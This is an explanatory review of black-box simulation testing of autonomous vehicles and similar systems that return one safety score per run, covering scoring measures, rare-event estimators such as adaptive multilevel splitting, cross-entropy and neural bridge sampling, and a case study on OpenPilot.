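# Black-box safety testing of autonomous systems with a single safety score

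## What does a safety test that returns one number consist of?

Black-box safety testing measures how dangerous an autonomous system is without examining how it works inside. The system may be a self-driving car, an aircraft's collision-avoidance computer or a ship that steers itself. A tester runs it in a computer simulation under many conditions and judges it only by the results. In the simplest form of the method, each run produces a single score for how safe it was, and the tester has to base every conclusion on those scores.

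Engineers test in simulation largely because the alternatives, road testing and formal verification, work poorly. Serious accidents are so rare that demonstrating a car's safety on real roads could take hundreds of millions of miles, in some cases hundreds of billions, according to a study cited in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018). Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system never breaks a given rule. No one can prove that a car never crashes, because another driver can always steer into a blameless car, and proofs of weaker claims scale poorly to software built on large neural networks.

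*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies the term "black box" to any system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. A neural network with a billion published weights therefore counts. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) adds deliberate concealment to the definition. Ship simulations combine models from several suppliers, who share only compiled code so that nobody can read their algorithms.

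### The parts of the test

The *system under test* is the autonomous system whose safety we want to measure. It runs inside a *simulator*, which sends it camera images or other sensor readings, receives its steering and braking commands, and advances the simulation. A *scenario*, written X, is the full set of parameters for one run.

For example, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, on about a kilometre of simulated highway with five other cars. Their X is a list of 426 numbers. Four describe the weather, and eighteen give the starting position (two coordinates) and speed of each of the six cars. The other 404 are weights in a neural network that drives the five surrounding cars, so changing them changes how those cars drive.

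Some scenarios X are more common than others, so the test needs a *base distribution*, P0, which gives the probability of each scenario in normal operation. Norden and colleagues based theirs partly on data and partly on assumptions. The other drivers' behaviour comes from a model trained to imitate recorded human traffic. For the weather, every altitude of the sun from horizon to overhead is equally likely. Starting speeds lie between 15 and 25 metres per second and cluster around 20.

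The *safety score*, f, turns a finished run into one number, and low values mean danger. The *threshold*, γ (gamma), is the score below which a run counts as a failure. Put together, these define the quantity the whole exercise is after, the *failure probability*:

p = P0( f(X) < γ )

If we draw a scenario at random from normal operation and run it, p is the chance that the score is below the threshold.

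The failure probability p depends on the car, the score, the threshold and the base distribution. Suppose a car fails in 1 of 100 rainy runs and 1 of 10,000 dry ones. If it rains in a tenth of the runs, p is about 0.0011. If it rains in three tenths, p rises to about 0.0031, although the car is the same. In O'Kelly and colleagues' view, p is meaningful only insofar as one can estimate the base distribution.

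### Three tasks, two of which need P0

The same parts serve three different jobs, and Corso and colleagues organise their survey around them.

In falsification, the tester searches for any scenario X in which the system violates its safety requirement, meaning f(X) < γ, and stops after finding one. In most-likely failure analysis, the tester searches for the failing scenario with the highest probability under P0. Failure-probability estimation computes p, so its result is a number rather than a scenario.

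Falsification needs only the limits of what the tester may vary, not P0. Finding the most likely failure and estimating p both need P0. To find the most likely failure, a tester only has to rank scenarios by probability, so the answer would be the same if every probability in P0 were wrong by the same factor. An estimate of p depends on the probabilities themselves.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that the likelihood of a failure matters because, in many domains, a search can almost always find one. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any system to avoid a collision. A falsifier that is free to choose the other car's steering will find this case quickly, and the engineers will learn nothing from it. Norden and colleagues make the same complaint about the "exotic" scenarios that falsification tends to return.

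The complaint is fair, but a failure found by falsification is still a failure if the traffic model is wrong, whereas errors in P0 carry over into any estimate of p. Falsification cannot show that a system is safe, because a search that finds no failures may have been too weak to find them. For acceptance and certification, Corso and colleagues point to the failure probability, which O'Kelly, Norden and their colleagues designed the single-score test to estimate.

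### How a whole run becomes one number

A ten-second run at twenty steps per second has 200 time steps. With five other cars on the road, that makes 1,000 pairs of time step and car, each with its own level of danger. The usual way to reduce these to a single score is to keep only the level of the most dangerous pair.

The score that both driving papers use is *time-to-collision* (TTC), the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present velocities. When one car follows another in a straight line, it is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A 10-metre gap closing at 5 metres per second gives 2 seconds. If the gap is steady or growing, the vehicles would never touch and the TTC is infinite. The score for the run is the smallest value over all times t and all other vehicles i:

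f(X) = min over t, min over i, of TTC_i(t)

In a hypothetical run, the car ahead slows for one second, and the system under test then brakes to match its speed.

| Time | Gap | Closing speed | TTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 14 m | 3 m/s | 4.7 s |
| 1 s | 10 m | 5 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 2 s | 6.5 m | 2 m/s | 3.25 s |
| 3 s | 5.5 m | 0 m/s | infinite |

The run scores 2.0. A second car following behind, whose TTC never drops below 4 seconds, doesn't change the score. The run passes comfortably with γ at 0.1 seconds, the value Norden and colleagues chose for OpenPilot.

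A threshold for time to collision (TTC) that makes sense under one definition can be meaningless under another. Norden and colleagues compute TTC between the outlines of the two cars, so it falls to zero on contact. O'Kelly and colleagues had earlier measured from the *centre* of the tested car to the outline of the other one, so a crash still scores above zero. Their example videos include a crash and a near miss that both score 0.23 seconds.

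Other scores follow the same pattern. *Minimum distance* is the smallest gap to any other object during the run. In the table it is 5.5 metres, reached at 3 seconds, whereas the lowest TTC came at 1 second. *Peak deceleration* is the hardest braking in the run, with a minus sign so that lower scores still mean more danger. If the car ahead holds its speed from 1 second onwards, the tested car must have braked at 3 metres per second squared to close the difference in speed, and the run scores −3. A panic stop might score −8. Norden and colleagues also suggest scores for a single component, such as how badly the vision software confuses types of object. Computing such a score requires access to that software.

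*Robustness* is more systematic. The tester first writes the safety requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how signals behave over time, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Robustness then measures by how much the run satisfies or violates that statement. Take the requirement "always keep at least 5 metres", with d(t) for the gap at time t:

requirement: always ( d(t) − 5 ≥ 0 )

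robustness: ρ = min over t of ( d(t) − 5 )

The run in the table has a robustness of 5.5 − 5 = 0.5, so it satisfies the requirement by half a metre. If the requirement were 8 metres, the robustness would be −2.5, and the run would violate the requirement by 2.5 metres. For a rule this simple, robustness is the minimum distance minus the required distance, and the natural threshold is zero.

The method becomes worthwhile for compound rules. Corso and colleagues give the standard definition of a near mid-air collision: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and, at the same moment, less than 100 feet apart vertically. "Always" again becomes a minimum over time. Inside it, the aircraft are safe if either separation is large enough, and "either" becomes a maximum:

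ρ = min over t of max( horizontal − 500, vertical − 100 )

Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically score max(−100, 200) = 200 at that instant, so the rule holds. A computer can derive the score from the written requirement using fixed rules for combining its parts, with no further choices by the tester. A person still has to choose the requirement, and each of these scores has its own blind spots.

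### How much the tester gets to see

Getting one number per run is one of several levels of access a tester can have. The levels below run roughly from least to most access, though a higher level does not always include everything in the levels before it.

If the test returns only *pass or fail*, the tester can estimate p as the share of failures among runs drawn from P0. But a run that avoided a crash by five centimetres and a run on an empty road both return "pass", so a search for failures has nothing to guide it until it finds one.

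*One float per run* (a float is how computers store a number with a fractional part) lets the tester rank the passes. The tester can then change the scenario a little, run it again, and keep the change if the score went down. Repeating this many times moves the search towards more dangerous scenarios, without any knowledge of why the score fell. General-purpose optimisers work this way, and so do the sampling methods that estimate very small failure probabilities. Corso and colleagues note that these methods place few restrictions on the simulator and suit cases where its internal state is inaccessible "for implementation or privacy reasons". However, the search has to treat each scenario as a whole, and the space of possible scenarios grows exponentially with the number of time steps at which something can vary.

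*Step-by-step interaction* lets the tester intervene during the run. The best-known example is adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues applied to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. At each time step an algorithm picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a swerve by another vehicle, and observes what happens. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, list the functions that the simulator has to offer:

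| Function | What the tester sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Initialize | nothing | nothing; the run resets |
| Evaluate | a disturbance | the three outputs of the next three rows together |
| Transition | a disturbance | how probable that step was |
| MissDistance | nothing | how far the system is from a failure |
| IsEvent | nothing | whether a failure has occurred |
| IsTerminal | nothing | whether the run is over |

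The algorithm computes a reward from these outputs. It adds the logarithm of each ordinary step's probability, and subtracts the remaining miss distance only if the run ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the one with the highest total is the most probable. The algorithm learns by trial and error to produce such runs.

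Researchers disagree somewhat about whether this still counts as black-box testing. Norden and colleagues write that it requires a white-box model of the system. That seems too strong, because Lee and colleagues describe a version for simulators with hidden state that needs access only to the simulator's random-number generator. The algorithm chooses the seeds and never sees the state. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems (2020)*, too, the miss distance and the failure flag typically depend only on the output of the system under test. But the method does require more than one number per run. The tester needs a simulator that can pause, a probability for every step, and usually a distance for every step. Moss and colleagues derive the closing speed from two successive distances and feed it back into the search, which a tester with a single score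 per run could not do.

Even with step-by-step control, a partial view of the simulation makes testing harder, because different hidden situations can produce the same observation. Sitorus and colleagues faced this problem when testing a ship's collision avoidance against several hostile vessels. They gave their search algorithm a neural network with memory so that it could use the run's history to compensate for what the latest observation leaves out.

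*Gradients of the score* show how a small change in each scenario parameter would affect the score. For an X like the one in the OpenPilot test, each run gives 426 slopes, which the tester can use to change all the parameters in the direction that lowers the score fastest. A tester who gets only one float per run could approximate these slopes by changing one parameter at a time, but each step would take 427 runs. Real gradients require software that is differentiable from end to end, which Moss and colleagues consider unrealistic for driving systems whose perception and decision-making code the tester may not fully know.

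*Full logs* record where everything was at every moment. A tester with the table above can compute TTC, minimum distance, robustness or a new measure after the test, regardless of the original score. The logs also show which vehicle was involved and when, information that the minimum omits.

*Source code* lets testers explain a system's behavior and, if the system is small enough, prove things about it. For large systems, having the code often helps less than one would hope. OpenPilot's code is public, but Norden and colleagues still treated it as a black box when they estimated its failure rate. They used the code afterwards to find out why it had crashed.

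### Where the single-number test comes from

O'Kelly and colleagues set out the framework in 2018. It consists of a base distribution learned from traffic data, a continuous measure of safety, a threshold, and a driving system treated as a black box. In 2019, Norden and colleagues pointed out that each run needs to return just one floating-point number, because the calculation uses only f(X). Nobody has to change the car's software beyond what it takes to run it in a simulator, and the manufacturer can keep its design confidential from the testing algorithm.

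The 2019 paper also lists seven requirements for a testing framework.

- Safety: testing begins in a controlled setting, since trials on public roads put lives in danger.
- Efficiency: the test keeps up with development, where new software may arrive daily.
- Coverage: it finds all the failures that are reasonably likely, rather than one spectacular case.
- Black-box interaction: it leaves the system whole and its workings confidential.
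- Adaptivity: the scenarios change as the system changes, because developers can end up fitting their software to a fixed set.
- Unbiasedness: prior beliefs, past performance and quirks of the test environment do not systematically distort the estimate of risk.
- Prioritised results: it ranks failures by importance, so that engineers know what to fix first.

The three authors worked at a company called Trustworthy AI, and the list reads rather like a specification of the method they go on to present. That doesn't make the list wrong, but its requirements are less neutral than they look. In particular, "unbiasedness" covers the statistics and the environment but not the choice of f, although the paper concedes elsewhere that a single objective introduces its own bias.

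Of the test's requirements, black-box interaction does the most to justify returning a single number. The case for it rests on confidentiality and on what Norden and colleagues call integrity, which means that a test should measure the risk of the system that will be on the road. They give two reasons why a test that takes the system apart fails to do this.

Component tests miss failures at the interfaces between components, as a crash in the OpenPilot simulations illustrates. Low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly attached a large uncertainty to its estimate of where the car ahead was. The planning software then computed a path that was safe for the estimated position. But the estimate had shifted well forward, the planner did not handle the uncertainty cautiously, and OpenPilot accelerated into the car in front. Neither module failed catastrophically, and separate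 tests would have shown the perception software reporting its uncertainty correctly and the planner producing a sound path. Sitorus and colleagues make the same point about ships, where a failure can arise from interactions between subsystems that each work correctly.

This supports testing the whole system, but it does not show that one number is enough, because the score could show only that the run had gone wrong. To trace the fault to the gap between perception and planning, the team had to read OpenPilot's debug output, which requires much more access than reading a score.

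Their other reason is that test hooks inserted between components can change the failures themselves. This is plausible, particularly in software where message timing affects behaviour, but the paper includes no experiment to support it. The standard is also hard to meet. The team tested OpenPilot whole, with no probes between its modules, but their version still differed somewhat from the one customers drive. OpenPilot's modules normally exchange messages asynchronously, in an order that can vary from run to run. To make runs repeatable, the team forced the control components to execute in sequence and moved the low-level tracking of steering and throttle into the simulator. The simulated car also lacked the radar that most OpenPilot cars carry.

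## How can a failure rate be estimated from that number alone?

### Plain sampling

The simplest estimate of p is the share of failures among N runs drawn at random from P0. Statisticians call this naive Monte Carlo, or plain sampling.

On average the estimate equals p, but any one test will come out somewhat high or low, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). An error of 0.0001 is negligible if p is 0.5 and ruinous if p is 0.0001, so we divide by p to get the relative error e. Solving for N then gives the number of runs:

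e = √( (1 − p) / (pN) )

N = (1 − p) / (p e²)

For a failure rate p of 1 in 10,000 and a relative error e of 10%, the number of runs needed, N, is 0.9999 / (0.0001 × 0.01) = 999,900, or about one million. At ten seconds per run, that is 116 days of simulated driving. A million runs should contain about 100 failures. When failures are rare, the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so a tester who wants a 10% error needs about 100 failures, regardless of how many runs it takes to find them.

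Since e is one standard deviation, the estimate will still differ from p by more than 10% in about a third of such tests. Getting it within 10% of p in 95% of tests takes about 3.8 million runs.

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes some published work for reporting failure rates without any indicator of statistical validity. The omission matters a lot when failures are few. One failure in 10,000 runs gives an estimated rate of 1 in 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800.

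A major advantage of plain sampling is that its error doesn't depend on how the system fails. If 30,000 runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate p is below 1 in 10,000. The faster methods lose some of this advantage.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Plain sampling treats each score as a mere pass or fail. Adaptive multilevel splitting (AMS) also makes use of the near misses. It rewrites the small probability p as a product of larger ones, using a series of levels L1 > L2 > … that end at γ:

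p = P( f < L1 ) × P( f < L2, given f < L1 ) × … × P( f < γ, given f < L(K−1) )

If each factor is about a half, a few hundred runs are enough to estimate it. Norden and colleagues used the following version.

1. Draw N scenarios from P0 and run them.
2. Sort the scenarios by score.
3. Set the next level L at the score that separates the safest fraction, δ, from the rest. If that score is already below γ, use γ instead.
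4. Multiply the running estimate of p (which starts at 1) by the fraction of scenarios that score below L.
5. Discard the safest fraction, and fill each empty place with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
6. Move each copy by T steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which change it at random but keep it below L.
7. Go back to step 2, and stop once the level has reached γ.

Step 6 moves the copies because an exact copy adds no new information. In the common Metropolis–Hastings version, the algorithm proposes a small change to the scenario, such as a slightly lower sun or a car that starts a metre closer. If the new scenario is only half as probable under P0 as the old one, the algorithm accepts it half the time. When it accepts, it runs the new scenario and goes back to the old one if the score is not below L. Each move takes at most one run.

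Take p = 1 in 10,000 again and start with N = 450 scenarios, as Norden and colleagues did. For illustration, suppose we discard half the scenarios at each level and move each copy 10 times. Thirteen halvings bring the probability down to 1 in 8,192, and a last factor of 0.82 brings it to 1 in 10,000. That makes 14 levels, counting γ itself. The starting scenarios take 450 runs, and each of the 13 rounds of copying requires 225 × 10 = 2,250, for a total of 29,700 runs.

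If the 450 scenarios at each level are independent draws from the region below the previous level, the squared relative error of the estimate is the sum of the squared relative errors of its factors. The plain-sampling formula gives 1/450 for a factor of a half. Thirteen of these, plus 0.22/450 for the last factor, make 0.0294, and the square root is 17%. Plain sampling with the same 29,700 runs would produce three failures on average, with a relative error of 58%. It would need about 340,000 runs to match AMS.

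The same calculation for other values of p shows where AMS starts to pay off.

| Failure probability | Runs AMS uses | Relative error, AMS | Relative error, plain sampling with the same runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13,950 | 12% | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,700 | 15% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,700 | 17% | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 43,200 | 21% | 481% |

Making the failure a hundred times rarer adds only six or seven levels, so the squared relative error of AMS grows with log(1/p), while that of plain sampling with a fixed number of runs grows with 1/p. For common failures, AMS wastes runs on moving copies. The measurements on OpenPilot fit this pattern fairly well. AMS did worse than plain sampling for events more common than about 1 in 1,000 and reduced the variance by up to a factor of 10 for the rarest events.

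The independence assumption favors AMS, because half of the scenarios at each level are copies of the other half, changed by ten small moves. If the resemblance between them triples the variance, the error in our example rises from 17% to 30%. If it multiplies the variance by 11, AMS has no advantage left. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), Arief, Bai and colleagues knew of no proof that AMS stays efficient when the Metropolis–Hastings moves are taken into account.

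The moves also get harder as the number of scenario parameters grows. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, practitioners reported that they already use similar methods, which engineers often call subset simulation, and named high-dimensional scenario spaces as a key limitation.

AMS works only with a graded score. With a pass/fail result there is no intermediate level to set, so the first factor is p itself and AMS reduces to plain sampling. In the example, the 450 starting scenarios have about a 4% chance of including a failure. A graded score lets the tester pick out the 225 that came closest to failing, although none of them failed.

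### Why a poor score does not bias the estimate

It may seem that a score which guides the search badly must give a wrong p. On average it doesn't, provided we keep the definition of failure fixed. (Whether the score defines failure well is a separate problem, score bias.)

The proof tracks weights, beginning with 1/450 for each of the 450 starting scenarios. The expected total weight in any set of scenarios is then that set's probability under P0, as in plain sampling.

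Suppose that 225 of the 450 scenarios survive the first level. AMS replaces the others with copies of randomly chosen survivors and halves the estimate, which is equivalent to reducing each scenario's weight from 1/450 to 1/900. Each survivor gets one copy on average, so the expected total weight of a survivor and its copies is 2/900 = 1/450, the same as the survivor's original weight.

The moves don't bias the estimate either. If scenarios follow P0 within a region before a Markov chain Monte Carlo move, they still follow it afterwards. So at each level, the expected weight of any set of scenarios below that level remains its probability under P0. When the level reaches γ, the expected weight of the failures is p. This holds even if the score is a poor guide to which scenarios to copy.

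This argument is exact if the tester fixes the levels in advance and moves every scenario, including the survivors. AMS sets its levels using the current scenarios, and the version above moves only the copies. Norden and colleagues claim that AMS is unbiased, citing *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (2014), which assumes exact sampling from below each level. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) extends the result to a wider family of methods. When N is large, any remaining bias should be small compared with the random error. For a stricter estimate, a tester can use one AMS run to choose the levels and a second, with those levels fixed, to estimate p.

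AMS can be right on average and still give too low an estimate in most runs. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of p, split equally between two kinds of failure. The score falls steadily as scenarios approach the first kind, rear-end crashes, but stays high until just before impact in the second. AMS will therefore tend to discard early the scenarios that would lead to the second kind. If 19 runs out of 20 miss that kind and return p/2, and the other run catches it and returns 10.5p, the average is exactly p. But a tester who runs AMS once will most likely report half the true rate and see only one of the two kinds of failure.

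The score affects how much the estimates scatter and which failures a single test finds. If the moves were perfect, it would have neither effect, because any graded score would give the 17% scatter in the example. Problems arise when the region below a level is split into separate parts, because small changes to a scenario can't cross from one part to another.

Researchers have studied the choice of score most closely for processes that unfold in time, where the method copies a simulation midway and lets the copies continue differently. This requires more access than one score per run. The best possible score in that setting is the *committor*, the probability that the process will reach failure before it returns to safety. A car ten metres behind a braking truck has a much higher committor on ice than on a dry road, although the distance is the same.

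The committor is not known in advance. According to *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2018), finding it typically requires solving a differential equation, which is harder than estimating the rare probability. An easier option is to learn an approximate committor from data and use that as the score. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) found that this can improve precision over hand-picked scores.

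*On a new class of score functions to estimate tail probabilities* (2018) cites a proof that, for large N, the variance of the AMS estimate never exceeds 2p(1 − p)/N, however poor the score. This is twice the variance of plain sampling with N runs, and AMS also requires additional simulation. But N may have to be very large before this kind of result applies. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that with a score other than the committor, the variance can peak sharply and the estimate can converge much more slowly than the usual theory predicts.

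*A rare event algorithm links transitions in turbulent flows with activated nucleations* (2018) is less cautious, saying that the user notices at once when a bad score stops the algorithm from producing rare events. That is true if the search finds nothing, but if it finds one kind of failure and misses another, the output looks normal. The same paper recommends repeating the search with several scores to find different sets of paths, which seems like good advice for driving tests too.

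### The cross-entropy method

A tester can also draw scenarios from a distribution in which failures are common and correct the estimate afterwards. This is *importance sampling*. If heavy rain occurs in 1% of normal driving but in 50% of the test runs, each failure in heavy rain counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 of a failure. Aviation uses the same method. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) recommends it for near mid-air collisions, which are too rare for ordinary simulation.

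The ideal test distribution is P0 restricted to the failures. Every run would then be a failure with the same correction factor, the failure rate p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But computing that factor requires already knowing p.

The cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used in 2018, approaches the ideal sampling distribution in rounds. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters and draws a few thousand scenarios from the current one. The tester uses the lowest-scoring scenarios, say the lowest 1%, as stand-ins for failures. The tester then adjusts the parameters to make similar scenarios more probable, correcting for the difference between the current distribution and P0, and draws again. After the last round, the tester estimates p from a fresh sample drawn from the best distribution.

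The corrections are fragile when X has many parameters, because the overall factor is a product over all of them. If the test distribution differs from P0 by 5% in each of 400 parameters, and the differences are all in the same direction, the product is about 300 million. A few runs with huge factors can then dominate the estimate. To prevent this, O'Kelly and colleagues allowed the average of each of the 404 driver-behaviour weights to shift by at most 0.01. Even within this limit, the method made driving more dangerous by moving the other cars to box in the tested one and making the cars behind it 20% faster.

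The team tested two driving systems on a simulated stretch of the I-80 highway in California, and the method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. For the system that drove by laser ranging (lidar), they report a variance 2 to 16 times lower, depending on the threshold. They had 1.3 million runs of this system from plain sampling as a reference. The table gives failures per million runs, with standard errors.

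| Threshold | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The gain here is modest. At 0.14 seconds the standard error falls from 14.1 to 8.9, so the variance is about 2.5 times lower, but at 0.20 seconds there is no gain. At 0.19 seconds the cross-entropy estimate is also about 2.5 standard errors below the reference, a larger gap than one would expect from chance alone.

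The 100,000 runs also exclude those used to learn the distribution, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. If the team had used all 600,000 runs for plain sampling, the standard error at 0.14 seconds would have been about 4.5, half that of the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method compares better with plain sampling on the second system, which drove by camera. Learning took only 20,000 runs there, and even with those included, the variance at the rarest threshold was more than four times lower than with plain sampling. A learned distribution also gives engineers many dangerous scenarios to study.

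### Neural bridge sampling

Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, set out to improve on AMS by replacing its hard levels with soft ones. In AMS, a scenario just above the level is out. In neural bridge sampling it stays in, with its probability multiplied by

exp( −β × ( f(X) − γ ) )   for f(X) above γ

and left unchanged for failures. With β = 0 this is just P0. As β grows, the safe scenarios fade away until only failures remain. The algorithm raises β in stages, as AMS lowers its levels, and multiplies together the estimated ratios between stages to get p.

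A soft level has a slope, so the algorithm can use the gradient of the score to find changes that make a scenario more dangerous. It calculates its moves using the laws of motion for a ball rolling over a landscape where low scores are valleys. This explores the possible scenarios much faster than random steps would.

The "neural" part helps estimate the ratios. These estimates are accurate only if the scenarios from one stage overlap well with those from the next, so at each stage the algorithm trains a neural network to stretch and bend the space of scenarios until the current ones roughly follow a standard bell curve. Once the scenarios from both stages have this shape, they overlap. Training the network takes no extra simulation runs, although using it adds a few.

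Strictly speaking, the method needs more than a single number, because every run has to return the gradient as well as the score. The tester can avoid this by fitting a surrogate model, a fast-to-compute approximation of the score, to past runs and taking the gradients from it. The simulator then has to return only the score.

Sinha and colleagues compared the methods on six problems, with 50,000 to 100,000 runs per test and ten repeats. The table converts their mean-square errors into relative errors.

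| Problem | Failure probability | Plain | AMS | Bridge sampling without the network | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic function | 3.6 in a million | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | 16 in a million | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | 23 in a million | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | 240 in a million | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | about 25 in a million | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
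| WorldModelRacer | about 9.5 in a million | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

In MountainCar, a neural network drives an underpowered car up a hill. Other researchers had formally proved that it succeeds from every starting position in a given range, as long as the car starts at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a tiny random starting speed, and it failed about once in 60,000 runs. The failing scenarios form a thin, strongly curved region in which the random moves of AMS get stuck, so AMS probably gained little or nothing over plain sampling. Its measured error was larger than plain sampling's 49%, but the test had only ten repeats, and the 49% was probably luck, since the sample-size formula gives an error of at least 79% for plain sampling with this budget.

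The rockets had to land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad, in gusts described by 100 parameters. AMS worked well on these, and neural bridge sampling worked only somewhat better. Neural bridge sampling helped most with the two racing programs, which drive from images on randomly generated tracks. Their average rewards were almost identical, at 903 and 899, but AttentionAgentRacer was roughly two and a half times as likely to perform disastrously, with a reward of 150 or less. Plain sampling could not detect this difference.

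The racing simulator provided no gradients, so the team used a surrogate. This result is the most relevant to a single-score test because it shows that the method can work with one number per run. However, these scenarios had only 24 parameters, and a surrogate for the 426 parameters of the OpenPilot test would be much harder to fit.

### Estimates from pass/fail results

Arief, Bai and their colleagues worried more about wrong estimates that look right than about speed. They give an example of how importance sampling can produce them. Suppose X is a number drawn from a standard bell curve, and the system fails if X is above 4 or below −3. The true failure probability is about 1 in 720, nearly all of it from the lower side. A tester who knows only about the upper failures draws from a bell curve centred on 4. The chance that any one draw lands below −3 is then about 1 in 800 billion, so the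 test estimates only the probability of the upper failures, about 1 in 32,000, which is 44 times too low. The estimates also agree closely with each other, so the computed error is small despite the missed failures.

In a two-dimensional test problem, a simple version of the cross-entropy method underestimated the failure rate by about 50% while mostly reporting a relative error under 5%. AMS underestimated it by 30% to 40%. AMS is proven to be right on average, but most individual estimates can still be too low.

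*Certifiable deep importance sampling* gives an upper bound on the failure rate p instead of estimating p itself. It needs only a pass or fail for each run and one strong assumption: if a scenario fails, every more extreme scenario fails too. Under this assumption, if the only parameter is how hard the car ahead brakes, a pass at 5 metres per second squared would guarantee a pass at 4.

Arief and colleagues first collect passes and failures and train a neural network to separate them. They then enlarge the region that the network labels as failing until it covers everything the passes have not ruled out. Under the assumption, this region contains every true failure, so its probability is at least p. An optimiser finds the most likely scenario in each part of the region, and importance sampling around all of these points estimates the region's probability. This last stage uses the network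 to check whether each scenario falls in the region, so it needs no further simulation.

They applied the method to a car following a human driver who changes the throttle every four seconds for a minute, which gives 15 parameters. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. They estimated that the new method could determine whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million with 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds of computing, while plain sampling would take 3.7 months.

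The assumption suits this example, where harder braking is always worse, but it fits many others badly. For example, a car that merges well ahead of the tested one or well behind it is harmless, while the dangerous merges are those in between. Pass/fail results alone are also not quite enough in practice, because the network must be trained on some failures. Arief and colleagues suggest getting these from the cross-entropy method or AMS, both of which need a graded score.

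An upper bound can be too loose to be useful, for instance when comparing two cars of similar safety. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) therefore tries the method without the enlarged region. This gives an estimate of p but no guarantee. In one test, a car cut in front of the autonomous one while another tailgated it. The other test added random noise to every pixel of traffic-sign images and checked whether a classifier misread them.

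| Method | Cut-in test: speed-up | Cut-in test: result ÷ reference p | Traffic signs: speed-up | Traffic signs: result ÷ reference p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guarantee | 2.4 times | 1.01 | 43 times | 1.02 |
| Upper bound | 13 times | 5.3 | 154 times | 14.3 |

The upper bound looks faster partly because the error is measured relative to the result, and the upper bound's result is too large. For still rarer misreadings, the version without a guarantee was 659 times faster than plain sampling, but the team calculated the plain-sampling figure from a formula because the runs would have taken too long. The speed-ups also leave out a lot of computing. For the traffic signs, the optimiser spent 72 hours finding the first 100 likely failures, then stopped with many more left to find.

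More recent work has tried to get guarantees without assuming so much about the shape of the failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a "probably approximately correct" bound, which means that the estimate is within a stated distance of the true probability with a stated confidence. The bound holds for a finite number of runs, whereas much of the theory behind AMS describes what happens as N goes to infinity.

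## What did such a test find on a commercial driving system?

In 2019, Norden and colleagues ran what they called the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial driving system. The system, OpenPilot, steers, accelerates and brakes on highways while the human driver stays responsible. Drivers had installed it on more than 4,500 vehicles and driven over 10 million miles with it, but nobody had published rigorous statistics on its safety.

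The authors had no affiliation with Comma AI, but they had a commercial interest in the outcome because their company sold this kind of testing, and a test that finds failures is easier to sell.

### Getting OpenPilot into a simulator

Setting up OpenPilot for the test took a lot of engineering, even though the test needs only one number per run. The software normally runs on the EON, a dashboard device with its own camera and processor, so the team built a modified version, TestPilot, that runs on ordinary computers. They connected it to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

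Comma AI distributed OpenPilot's neural networks only as compiled files for the EON's chip, so part of this open-source program was closed. The team used a feature of the chip's development kit to run these files on other hardware. They also wrote a fake camera driver that puts the simulator's images where OpenPilot expects camera frames.

OpenPilot also stamps its messages with the real time, but ten simulated seconds may take much more or less than ten real seconds to compute. TestPilot therefore gives OpenPilot the simulator's time instead. Together with the fixed order of execution, this keeps the software and the simulator synchronized.

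Each run used the kilometre of highway, the five other cars and the 426 parameters described earlier, and lasted at most 10 seconds, ending early if there was a crash. At a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the failure threshold of 0.1 seconds TTC corresponds to a gap of half a metre, so the failures include very near misses as well as crashes.

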